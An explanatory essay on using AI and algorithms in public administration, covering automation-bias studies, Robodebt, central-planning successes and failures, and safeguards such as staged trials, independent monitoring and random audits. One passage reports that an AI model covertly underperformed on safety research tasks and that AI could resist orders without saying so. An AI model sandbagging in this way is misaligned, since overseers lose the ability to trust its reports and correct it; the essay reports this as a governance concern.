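From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The low rate could mean that the software's advice was usually good, but researchers who studied the system reported that clerks lacked time and feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

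Experiments can show whether people catch errors, because the researcher knows which advice is wrong. A 2012 review of medical studies by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2023, when 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced handled wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

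In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to accept advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The last experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants soon after the benefits affair, showed no such pattern. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert.

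Experienced staff can also reject wrong advice when they have information the system lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child welfare workers some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the scores with callers' accounts and family records.

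Even a fairly good reviewer can make results worse. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 5% wrong. The reviewer catches half of these errors, but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The number of errors changes from 50 to

50 − 25 + 0.02 × 950 = 44.

Now suppose a better AI gets only 1% wrong. The same reviewer turns 10 errors into

10 − 5 + 0.02 × 990 ≈ 25.

In general, if the AI's error rate is *p*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct decisions, review reduces errors only when

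*pc* > (1 − *p*)*w*.

Across 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were not.

So adding a human reviewer may be a poor way to make a strong system more accurate. A government might still want one, because a reviewer can explain a decision to the person it affects and be punished for carelessness. But a reviewer who has two minutes for each case and sees only the system's summary mostly serves as someone to blame.

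### Would AI run a ministry better?

Human officials made most of the worst decisions in both scandals, so replacing more of them might seem better. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI able to match skilled people across most tasks would beat human officials on scale, cost and quality. They imagine several AI agents sharing a policy analyst's work. One reviews the regulations, another checks court cases and a third contacts outsiders for data, while a human administrator approves or rejects the result.

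They also think smarter systems could be fairer. The American tax agency audits many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. These audits fall heavily on Black single mothers. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich, and could consider a family's circumstances before starting an audit over a small discrepancy. By the same reasoning, it could have checked when a welfare recipient worked before dividing her income by 26.

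Bullock and colleagues worry that such a state could threaten liberty. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that had learned from people to roll slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. Enforcing the law that strictly against every human driver would seem draconian, but cheap AI monitoring could make it possible. They also see the opposite danger, that private groups with powerful AI could become too hard to govern.

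Farrell and Shalizi reply in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this picture misunderstands administration by assuming that leaders' orders get distorted on the way down, so that obedient software would fix the problem. They draw on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that orders from the center account for only a small part of coordination, and that officials do the rest by adjusting to each other, often revising the goal along the way. During the Second World War, for example, American production officials had to keep compromising between military and civilian needs.

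On this view, odd cases are valuable because an official who meets one may come to understand the policy better and apply it differently next time, whereas an algorithm tends to force the case into an existing category. Even helpful uses of AI can hide problems. For example, the American armed services use so many different terms that they sometimes fail to coordinate, and language models are very good at translating between them. But some of the differences in wording reflect real differences in how each service operates, and a smooth translation can conceal these until an operation goes wrong.

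The two sides are partly describing different kinds of work. Bullock and colleagues are persuasive about tasks with a clear standard, such as finding a relevant court ruling. Farrell and Shalizi are persuasive about choices between goals, and that part of their argument doesn't depend on how capable the models become. One example in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* even supports Farrell and Shalizi. A fraud detection model identified sham firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

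AI agents may learn to negotiate as well. An agent for the transport ministry could bargain with one for the finance ministry and reach a deal in seconds. Somebody would still need the authority to accept the deal and would have to defend it to whoever lost out.

### Officials as a check on rulers

A ruler who needs thousands of people to carry out a policy has to worry about whether they will. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this to citizens in general. States have depended on their people for taxes, soldiers and labor, including administrative work, and this gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. This pressure may have mattered even more than elections. If AI does the work, rulers have less need to keep people willing to cooperate.

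*Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) reports Sparks and Jayaram's argument that automating routine decisions makes people freer and more equal, because a claimant no longer depends on the whims of the official at the desk. They defend automation on the same grounds as the rule of law. The argument is a good one where the problem is petty favoritism, but it is much weaker when the rule itself is unlawful, as it was in Australia, because the software then applies that rule to everyone.

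Officials have a mixed record of stopping bad policies. Soviet ministries blocked OGAS, but mainly to protect their own power. Chinese officials enforced the one-child policy with great brutality. In Australia, according to the Prime Minister's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, public servants were among those who raised concerns for almost five years, which ministers from the rival party dismissed or ignored. Other public servants hid the problem. Still, a bad policy that needs many people to carry it out gives more of them a chance to object, leak a document or testify later.

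An official who refuses an order can give a reason, and a court or a minister can judge whether it was a good one. An AI might resist too, but perhaps not openly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

Schneier on Security proposes using AI to strengthen individual judges, legislators and other officials instead of automating a central authority's decisions. That would preserve more points where someone can object, but would give up some of the savings and consistency that attract governments to automation.

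### What the law requires

The European Union, the United States and Canada all place duties on public bodies that automate decisions. The oldest European rule, in the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with serious effects, though national law can authorize exceptions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The rule might therefore still apply to a public body whose officials sign whatever the software recommends.

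The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A public body has to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system, register its use and assign competent people to oversee it. It also has to tell the people affected, who can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

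An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies using AI as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them and giving people a way to appeal. They were to stop using systems that didn't comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum gives citizens no right to sue, and a president can replace it without asking Congress. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was barely a year old.

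Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to answer a questionnaire that places each system on one of four levels, according to how much harm it could do, and to publish the result. Departments must also notify people, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The experiments on human review suggest that this requirement will help only if that person has the time and information to disagree.

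Robodebt would probably fall outside both the AI Act and the American memorandum, because neither treats simple arithmetic with fixed rules as AI. The Canadian directive would cover it, since it applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment about a client. But all three deal mainly with decisions about particular people or groups. If an AI adviser had recommended income averaging to the cabinet and ministers had adopted it, their duties would have applied at most to the debt notices, not to the advice.

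## When has central optimization worked?

Many of the schemes described so far went badly, but grid operators across much of the United States use central computers to choose every few minutes which power plants should run, and the power supply is mostly reliable. American war production, the eradication of smallpox and large retailers' daily planning are also reputed to be successes. Some of these cases are better evidence for central optimization than others.

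### Electricity dispatch

Grids can store only a little of the electricity they use, so supply has to match demand almost exactly at every moment. *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) describes how the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, does this. ERCOT coordinates more than 1,460 generating units for over 27 million customers. Plant owners submit the prices at which they will produce, and every five minutes software searches for the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading a power line. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, uses similar software that plans about ten minutes ahead, according to the federal energy regulator, FERC (2020).

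Hedman (2025), in *Summer Tutorial*, gives a small example. A plant at A produces power for $50 per megawatt-hour, and a plant at B for $60. Customers at B need 110 megawatts, but the line from A can carry only 100. The best plan is to take 100 megawatts from A and 10 from B, which costs

100 × 50 + 10 × 60 = $5,600 an hour.

The price at each place is the cost of delivering one more megawatt there. It is $50 at A and $60 at B, because the line is full and only the plant at B can supply more power there. These local prices are shadow prices, like those Kantorovich calculated for factories. The line also has a shadow price of $10 an hour, the amount saved if it could carry one more megawatt of the cheaper power from A.

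Anyone can check that no cheaper plan exists. Producing all 110 megawatts at B would cost $6,600 an hour. Each megawatt from A saves $10, but the line can carry only 100, so the savings can't exceed $1,000 and no plan can cost less than $5,600. Linear programming solvers can give the same kind of proof for a problem with thousands of plants.

Prices on real grids can be much less intuitive, because power spreads over every available path. In one of Hedman's three-place networks, the plants charge $50 and $100, but the price at one place is $125. Delivering another megawatt there without overloading a line requires the cheap plant to produce half a megawatt less and the expensive one 1.5 megawatts more, which costs 1.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $125. In another network, the price at one place is −$50, because using more power there relieves a crowded line. An official would be unlikely to guess either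 price without a computer.

#### What it saves

*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) gives the best estimate of the savings by comparing American regions that adopted market dispatch at different times between 1999 and 2012. Before the change, utilities mostly decided which of their own plants to run. Cicala found that the change cut production costs by 5%, increased electricity trade between areas by 25%, and reduced the cost of running uneconomical plants by 16%. An earlier version of the study estimated the savings at $3 billion a year, according to NBER's *Imperfect Electricity Markets versus Imperfect Regulation* (2017).

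Grid operators also report large savings, but they are judging their own work. Electric Energy Online (2026) reports $1.62 billion in benefits for 2025 from a market that lets western grids trade power in real time. In December 2025, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, began deciding every five minutes whether each available megawatt is worth more as power or as an emergency reserve, instead of fixing the reserves a day ahead. ERCOT (2025) projected that this would save more than $1 billion a year. Drake wrote in March 2026 that the change was bringing the expected benefits, but it had been in place for less than four months.

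Supporters of markets and supporters of planning can both claim this success, because a central computer chooses the plan from offers by competing owners. An owner who knows that a boiler is wearing out can ask a higher price without explaining why to the grid operator. Owners can also ask too much when they face little competition, so independent monitors watch for this. PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics, defines the goal as reliable power at "the lowest possible price, but no lower". Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) concludes that PJM's markets work, though imperfectly.

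The goal of optimizing a power grid is narrow because people have settled the harder questions elsewhere. In Texas, they set the price caps and decide how much reserves are worth. Pollution doesn't affect the result unless someone adds a tax or a limit. As Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the shadow price of a limit measures how much cheaper power would be if plants could emit slightly more.

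Dispatch also does little to make sure that enough plants exist and work. In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas, and millions of people lost power. Operators have since intervened far more often. Potomac Economics (2026), which monitors the Texas market, reports that they ordered plants to be available for between 202 and 613 plant-hours a year from 2017 to 2020, and for thousands every year since. Keeping extra plants ready makes shortages less likely, but it tends to lower prices, which gives companies less reason to build new plants.

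### American war production

In the Second World War, the United States at its peak made more munitions than Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. Many historians give much of the credit to a form of central planning, the Controlled Materials Plan.

The government had first tried giving contracts priority ratings, so that factories would make military goods before civilian ones. Officials didn't want the blame for delays, so they rated nearly everything A-1. The government then split A-1 into ten grades and later added higher ratings, up to AAA. A second system, which tried to control each manufacturer's use of a long list of materials, also disappointed.

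The Controlled Materials Plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Claimant agencies, such as the army and navy, told the War Production Board how much they needed. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed shares to subcontractors with their orders. Planners expected this to limit demand for other resources too, because a factory that gets less steel needs fewer workers and less rubber. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July, and by August it covered fourteen agencies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

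*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) shows that monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by the time the plan became compulsory. The yearly totals, which rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 in constant prices, had misled historians.

Suppose monthly output is one unit in January 1942, grows by one unit a month until June 1943, and then stays level. The total for 1943 is more than two and a half times the total for 1942, but a plan that began in July 1943 caused none of the increase.

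The metals were no longer very scarce either. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had received, though they had reasons to request more than they needed. For the next quarter, they requested 27.5% more carbon steel than the board expected to have. American officials weren't necessarily more honest with planners than Soviet managers were. The office that allocated aluminum parts for aircraft kept what amounted to two sets of books for about half a year.

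Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the mobilization was more like a gold rush, in which companies and workers hurried to take the government's generous contracts. Their timing argument is convincing, although their statistical tests can't rule out a small benefit from the plan. Washington still chose the goal, paid for many of the factories and bought most of what they made. The war is good evidence that a government can get a huge amount of something quickly if it knows what it wants and pays well, but much weaker evidence that officials can work out how to make it.

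### Smallpox

When the World Health Organization began its intensified smallpox campaign in 1967, 10 to 15 million people were catching the disease each year, and probably 1.5 to 2 million of them died. The last natural case occurred in October 1977. The campaign cost an average of $23 million a year. The Center for Global Development puts the total at $98 million from international donors and $200 million from the affected countries.

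Part of the improvement came from counting smallpox cases, rather than vaccinations as earlier programs had done. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, explains that several countries had reported vaccinating at least half their people every year, but smallpox remained common because the vaccine was poor and nobody supervised the work properly. From 1967 the campaign tracked cases, with a goal of zero. Later it added standards for speed, such as finding 75% of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and starting to contain them within 48 hours. Staff found that a few closely watched measures were more useful than many.

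Counting cases was difficult too. In India, reports passed through several offices, which delayed and sometimes changed them. The campaign therefore sent 130,000 health workers to search villages and, eventually, every house. They found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. In Indonesia, workers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asked where they had seen it. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, says that children between 8 and 12 know almost everything that happens in their village (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*).

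WHO could not give orders to national programs and left them to design their own methods, so the campaign counts as central optimization only in a loose sense. It had a single number to reduce and moved people and supplies to where they could reduce it most, but much of the planning was local.

Smallpox was also an unusually good target. It caused an obvious rash, had no animal host and left survivors immune for life. Properly made vaccine could survive tropical heat, though perhaps 80% of the vaccine meant for the program in 1967 was seriously substandard. WHO's history of the campaign warns that it can't serve as a template for other diseases.

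### Planning inside large retailers

Walmart had about $681 billion in sales in the year to January 2025, and it plans much of the flow of goods to its stores. Some socialists therefore see it as proof that planning can work on the scale of a country. Palladium's *How Capitalist Giants Use Socialist Cybernetic Planning* compares this kind of planning with Project Cybersyn but gives no figures on how much it saves.

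The essay's best argument is for sharing information. Suppose weekly sales of lawn chairs rise from 100 to 110, and every company keeps a week's sales in stock. The store orders 110 chairs to replace those it sold and 10 more to enlarge its stock. The chair maker sees orders rise from 100 to 120, so it orders 120 sets of parts plus 20 for its own stock. A 10% rise in sales has become a 40% rise in orders for parts. If the store shares its sales figures, its suppliers can see that customers want only 110 chairs a week.

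Planning has an advantage over a chain of separate orders, but Walmart's sales overstate how much it plans. About three-quarters of its sales revenue pays for the goods it sells, most of which other companies make. Those companies set their prices in a market, and Walmart can compare those prices. It also doesn't have to decide how many lawn chairs a country ought to have, because customers who dislike its choices can shop elsewhere.

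Retailers have problems with measurement too. Palladium describes how Amazon counts the items each warehouse worker scans and automatically warns those who fall behind. It links this pressure to an exceptionally large number of serious injuries. A company can do well on speed and profit while harming its workers in ways that neither figure measures.

Famous retailers are also the ones that survived. Target opened its first Canadian stores in 2013 and announced less than two years later that it would close all 133, partly because bad data in its inventory system had left shelves empty. Target's shareholders lost billions of dollars, but Canadians could buy groceries elsewhere, a choice people rarely have when a ministry's plan fails.

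### What the successes share

Central optimization has worked in electricity dispatch, the smallpox campaign and large retailers. Each has a narrow goal that most of the people involved accept. The people running them can measure results fairly directly, find out quickly when something goes wrong, and get prices or correction from outside. The table compares these cases with the others.

| Case | Goal | Measurement | Time to see results | Outside prices or correction |
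|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity dispatch | Narrow, accepted | Direct | Minutes | Competing offers, monitors |
| Smallpox campaign | Narrow, accepted | Direct from 1967 | Weeks | Independent inspections |
| Large retailers | Narrow, mostly accepted | Direct | Days | Market prices, rivals |
| War materials plan | Narrow, accepted | Inflated requests | Months | Little, with prices fixed |
| German forestry | Narrow, imposed on peasants | Direct for timber | Decades | Timber prices |
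| Tanzanian villages | Broad, imposed | People moved | A harvest or more | Little |
| One-child policy | Narrow, imposed | Births | Years | Very little |
| New York fire closures | Narrow, disputed | Travel time | Years | Elections, press |
| Robodebt | Narrow, disputed | Yearly averages | Years | Tribunal rulings, which officials ignored |

The failures generally lacked several of these conditions. Slow feedback is the most consistent difference, and could alone explain much of what happened to the German forests, since their owners measured the timber carefully and sold it at market prices. OGAS and Cybersyn are not in the table because neither ran an economy long enough to test its plans.

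The campaign against malaria failed even though its goal was as narrow and popular as the smallpox campaign's and it spent more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975. It gave its staff much more rigid instructions than the smallpox campaign did, which may have hurt it, but mosquitoes were also becoming resistant to the insecticides, and even a well-run program needs tools that work. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had also failed before the smallpox campaign succeeded.

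Managers in English hospitals gamed their waiting-time targets, but long waits still fell sharply. So imperfect measurement doesn't always ruin a policy, especially when the original problem is large and the cheating is fairly mild.

Central optimization also depends on whether people pass on the feedback. China had an advanced system for hospitals to report unusual pneumonia directly to the central authorities. As designed, the system would have met the conditions for direct measurement and fast feedback. But when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, hospitals turned to local officials instead of entering the cases, according to Palladium.

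### How much can a few famous cases predict?

These conditions are less certain than they look in the table, because they come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. It is also easy to call a goal narrow after a program has succeeded. A fairer test would classify new programs before anyone knew the results.

Books about planning also tend to cover disasters, a complaint DeLong made about Scott's book. Few people write about electricity dispatch, for example, except when there is a blackout. Suppose governments have tried 1,000 large schemes and 200 failed badly. If historians write about a tenth of the failures and a hundredth of the rest, readers will find accounts of 20 failures and 8 successes. They might conclude that 71% of such schemes fail badly, when the true figure is 20%.

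The outcomes of dramatic cases also have several causes. Cybersyn's supporters can reasonably blame the coup for ending it and American economic pressure for much of Chile's trouble. Palladium calls this pressure an economic siege. The United States cut off most credit, which made spare parts and imports harder to buy, though it did not block Chile's ports. The state of the economy in 1973 is therefore weak evidence of whether Beer's design was sound. But the late data, the alerts that went straight to Santiago and the absence of workers were apparent before the coup, and foreign pressure doesn't explain most of them. The case is therefore better evidence of how people used the system than of what it could have achieved.

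Cyberstride, a planning program of the 1970s, checked a dozen figures per factory against a few possible explanations. A language model can read a factory manager's letter about a broken machine, respond with a question and suggest a remedy that nobody had listed in advance. Failures that came from a lack of data or computing power are therefore weak evidence about what AI can do now.

The old programs were safer in other ways. A programmer could trace why Cyberstride had raised an alert, and a dispatch solver can prove that its plan is the cheapest under the stated limits. A language model's recommendation comes with no such proof. But a language model can turn a policy question into a formula, and an ordinary solver can then find the best answer. Officials could check the calculation, but they would still have to judge whether the formula left out something important.

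When officials give a language model a vague goal, it can also fill in which outcomes matter. Knowledge Problem quotes Stephen Phelan's observation in 2020 that people had specified those outcomes in every AI task up to then. They still do for electricity dispatch. If twenty ministries ask the same model, the answers may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, whereas twenty separate programs would probably have made different mistakes.

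The historical lessons about people should apply to AI advisers better than those about machines, because managers have the same reasons to hide spare capacity whether a clerk or a language model reads their reports.

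## Which safeguards do the cases suggest, and have they been tested?

Scott ends his book with four rules of thumb for planners: take small steps, favor changes that are easy to undo, plan on surprises, and plan on human inventiveness. Stafford Beer's viable system model adds a fifth, that a local unit should have a fixed time to solve its own problem before anyone above it steps in. Neither Scott nor Beer was writing about AI advice, but each rule can become a requirement that an official could check.

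| Rule | Requirement for an AI adviser | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Each proposal includes a version small enough to try on a few thousand people, with a prediction to check | Delay |
| Reversibility | Each proposal explains how to undo it, and the old system's staff and records stay until the trial ends | Paying for two systems |
| Surprises | Officials test the proposal against conditions missing from its data, such as a recession | Worse results in normal times |
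| Human inventiveness | Staff can depart from the new rule, and their reasons shape the next version | Less equal treatment |
| Local autonomy | The local office gets each alert first, and the software passes it up only after a deadline | Slower help with serious problems |

A system that learns from past records has difficulty planning for surprises. Valli Buttow (2024) warns in *Data-Driven Policy Making and Its Impacts on Regulation* that governments that calculate their options from past data may stop considering futures the data doesn't contain. Scott's favorite exception to planners' overconfidence is a leaflet from a Yale health clinic that advised people to eat as varied a diet as possible, because researchers would probably discover more essential nutrients.

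He supports his case for inventiveness with the example of two East German factories that depended heavily on a pair of employees with modest official positions. One improvised repairs, and the other drove around the country swapping soap powder and wine for spare parts. Neither role was in the official organization chart, so a system that optimized staffing from the chart would have had no basis for keeping them.

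### A proposal for welfare inspections

Suppose a city receives 16,000 welfare applications a year. Caseworkers send 7% of them to investigators, who find nothing wrong in half of those cases. An AI proposes new rules for choosing whom to investigate, and predicts that they will catch as many errors with far fewer wrongful investigations.

The city first runs the rules on new applications without acting on the results. Investigators check the applications that the AI or the caseworkers flag, without knowing who flagged them. They also check a random sample of the applications that neither flagged, to learn what both missed.

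The next step is a three-month live trial in which a lottery assigns 2,000 applications to the AI's rules and 2,000 to caseworkers. The caseworkers should produce about 70 wrongful investigations. Before starting, the city commits in writing to end the trial if the AI's rules produce at least 25 more wrongful investigations than the caseworkers do. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

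The trial is much worse at detecting harm to small groups. Suppose a tenth of applicants are single parents, and the new rules double their wrongful investigations from 7 to 14. Chance often produces gaps of several cases, so a similarly strict test would detect the doubling a little less than half the time. A year-long trial would detect it about nine times in ten, but more parents would be wrongly investigated in the meantime.

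The city also withholds some measures from the AI and its developers, such as how many eligible people abandon their applications. A rule requiring five extra documents could reduce wrongful investigations by making people give up. If the city later uses the withheld measures to adjust the system, it will need new ones for the next trial.

Finally, applicants can appeal to an official who can restore their payments and suspend the rule. If three people win appeals over the same rule, the local office has ten working days to fix it. If it misses that deadline, the problem goes automatically to the head of the welfare department, a step that Robodebt's appeals system lacked.

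### Amsterdam's trial

Amsterdam ran a real trial much like this one with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

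Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud model on about eleven months of applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers changed how much weight different past cases had in training, and most of that gap disappeared.

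From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. In November, the city announced that it was shelving the pilot.

Staging the trial worked. The city found a serious bias before it could hurt anyone, and it stopped within months when the live results were poor. But the model completely replaced caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. A lottery like the one in the invented city would have kept a comparison group.

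Lighthouse Reports' figures also show why the stopping condition has to specify a measure of fairness. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly. The model was therefore unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and to Dutch applicants by the second. Amsterdam chose the first because it cared most about who bore the burden of needless investigations.

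The correction also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Because the developers were adjusting the model for nationality, the figures on parents served somewhat like a withheld measure and showed harm that the main measure missed. This is useful evidence for the idea, although the city did not plan it as a test.

### British trials of office AI

Amsterdam tested a screening model, while most official trials of newer AI tools have examined whether they save civil servants time. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave 3,549 staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant from October 2024 to March 2025. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that it saved each user 19 minutes a day.

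The evaluation improved on earlier ones by surveying 2,535 staff without a license. But the department had handed out licenses first-come, first-served, often to volunteers, who may have been unusually keen on AI. A lottery would have removed much of this problem with little extra effort. The evaluation also had no measurements from before the trial and relied on people's own estimates of time saved.

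An earlier trial with 20,000 civil servants reported savings of 26 minutes a day but had no formal comparison group. A minister still told UK Parliament (2025) that it had "used a robust methodology". Officials who buy AI advice will often also judge whether the purchase was a success, so they have some reason to be generous.

The team behind a chatbot for the UK government's website took smaller steps. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a four-week test in which 641 people asked 2,670 questions. In an earlier web pilot, the team timed people on set tasks and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. Scoring answers by hand is a better way to find wrong ones than asking users whether they were satisfied.

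These trials can show whether a tool helps people write emails or find information, but not whether it recommends good policies. A trial of policy advice would have to compare outcomes where governments followed the advice with outcomes where they didn't, and the results could take years.

### Independent measurement

The best evidence for independent measurement comes from China's air monitors. Until 2012, city officials collected readings from local stations and sent them to the central government, which judged those officials partly on pollution. The government then automated the stations to send readings to Beijing in real time.

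Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of fine dust, immediately rose by 35% of the post-automation average. The instruments for measuring PM10 had not changed, and satellite readings showed no jump in pollution then, so Greenstone and colleagues conclude that cities had been underreporting it. An AI adviser using the old figures would have underestimated PM10 levels by about a third.

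The public seems to have benefited too, since online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply, though the government was also publicizing pollution more at the time. The upgrade was expected to cost more than 2 billion yuan, mostly for equipment to measure pollutants the stations had not tracked before.

Officials then adapted to the new system. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that cities concentrated on the areas around the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. This was a real improvement for people living near a monitor, but it is also an example of Goodhart's law. Other officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings.

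In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the chance of a city giving other contracts to the firm that monitored it then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that these contracts undid 65 to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them.

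Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, suggests more innocent explanations. A city might naturally hire a firm that already works there. It might also move polluters a few kilometers away from a station, which would really clean the air at the station without changing a satellite reading that covers a much larger area. However, the rise in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which is hard to explain by convenience. Yang also fairly points out that officials who once cheated without giving anything in return now had to award contracts to do it.

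The same thing can happen where officials face elections. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* finds that a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had warned of bad air.

A government that uses AI advice should therefore have the results measured by a body independent of both the ministry that follows the advice and the company that sells it. It should also bar that body from selling anything else to either of them. The Chinese studies strongly support this for human officials, but they don't test it on AI advice.

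### Random audits

Measuring everything independently is expensive, so a government can check a few cases at random instead. In 2003, Brazil began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. By 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had already been audited. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited group. Because a lottery chose both groups, the earlier audit is the likely reason for the difference.

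Audits in Brazil worked mainly by making mayors more afraid of legal trouble. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, this effect was concentrated in places with a local court district. News of the audits also spread to neighboring municipalities, where corruption fell by 7.5% if there was a local AM radio station, but there was no sign of such an effect in those without local media.

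Auditing a municipality took 10 to 15 people one or two weeks, or 10 to 30 person-weeks of skilled work. But Avis and colleagues estimate that the program reduced corruption by about R$567,000 per municipality per year.

Audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as misfiled documents and badly stored supplies. Most bad AI advice will probably resemble mismanagement more than theft. Fear of prosecution can't prevent mistakes people don't know they are making, so an audit of AI advice would help only if someone used its findings to correct the system.

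Random audits work better for individual decisions than for policies. If 1% of an AI's benefit decisions are wrong, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But a cabinet may adopt only a few major AI recommendations a year, and it can't learn much from a random sample of five.

### Asking other models and the public

A cabinet could ask several AI models about each major decision and examine any disagreement. This is cheap and takes minutes, but it works only if the models make different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than they would have by guessing. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

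So disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the advice is good. This evidence comes from test questions with known answers, though, and models may differ more on policy, where their developers' values matter. People may provide a more independent check. In Amsterdam, the original model tended to wrongly flag men and foreigners, while caseworkers tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

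Citizen panels can raise objections that models are not designed to produce. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) argues that involving residents in decisions about city AI lets them debate values and trade-offs. Amsterdam consulted a 15-member Participation Council of welfare recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, its system for screening welfare applications. The council persuaded the developers to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age. In March 2022 it called for the project to end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

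The city went ahead with the pilot despite the council's objections. The pilot's manager thought the council would never have accepted any version, which may be true, since it mainly objected to the idea itself. But the council's doubts look reasonable now, because the pilot led to more investigations and hardly improved targeting. A government can ignore a panel that only advises. Giving the panel a veto could stop a bad system, but it might also let 15 people block one that would help thousands of others.

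The evidence on both of these safeguards is indirect. Kim's study did not involve policy advice, and Amsterdam did not compare projects with and without a panel. The evidence on appeals is also indirect, because Robodebt shows how an appeal route can fail but not how much a better one would improve an AI's recommendations.

### When caution does harm

All these safeguards favor existing policy, which may be bad. When Amsterdam shelved Smart Check, it went back to its old process without having to test it in a pilot, even though caseworkers had their own biases and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong.

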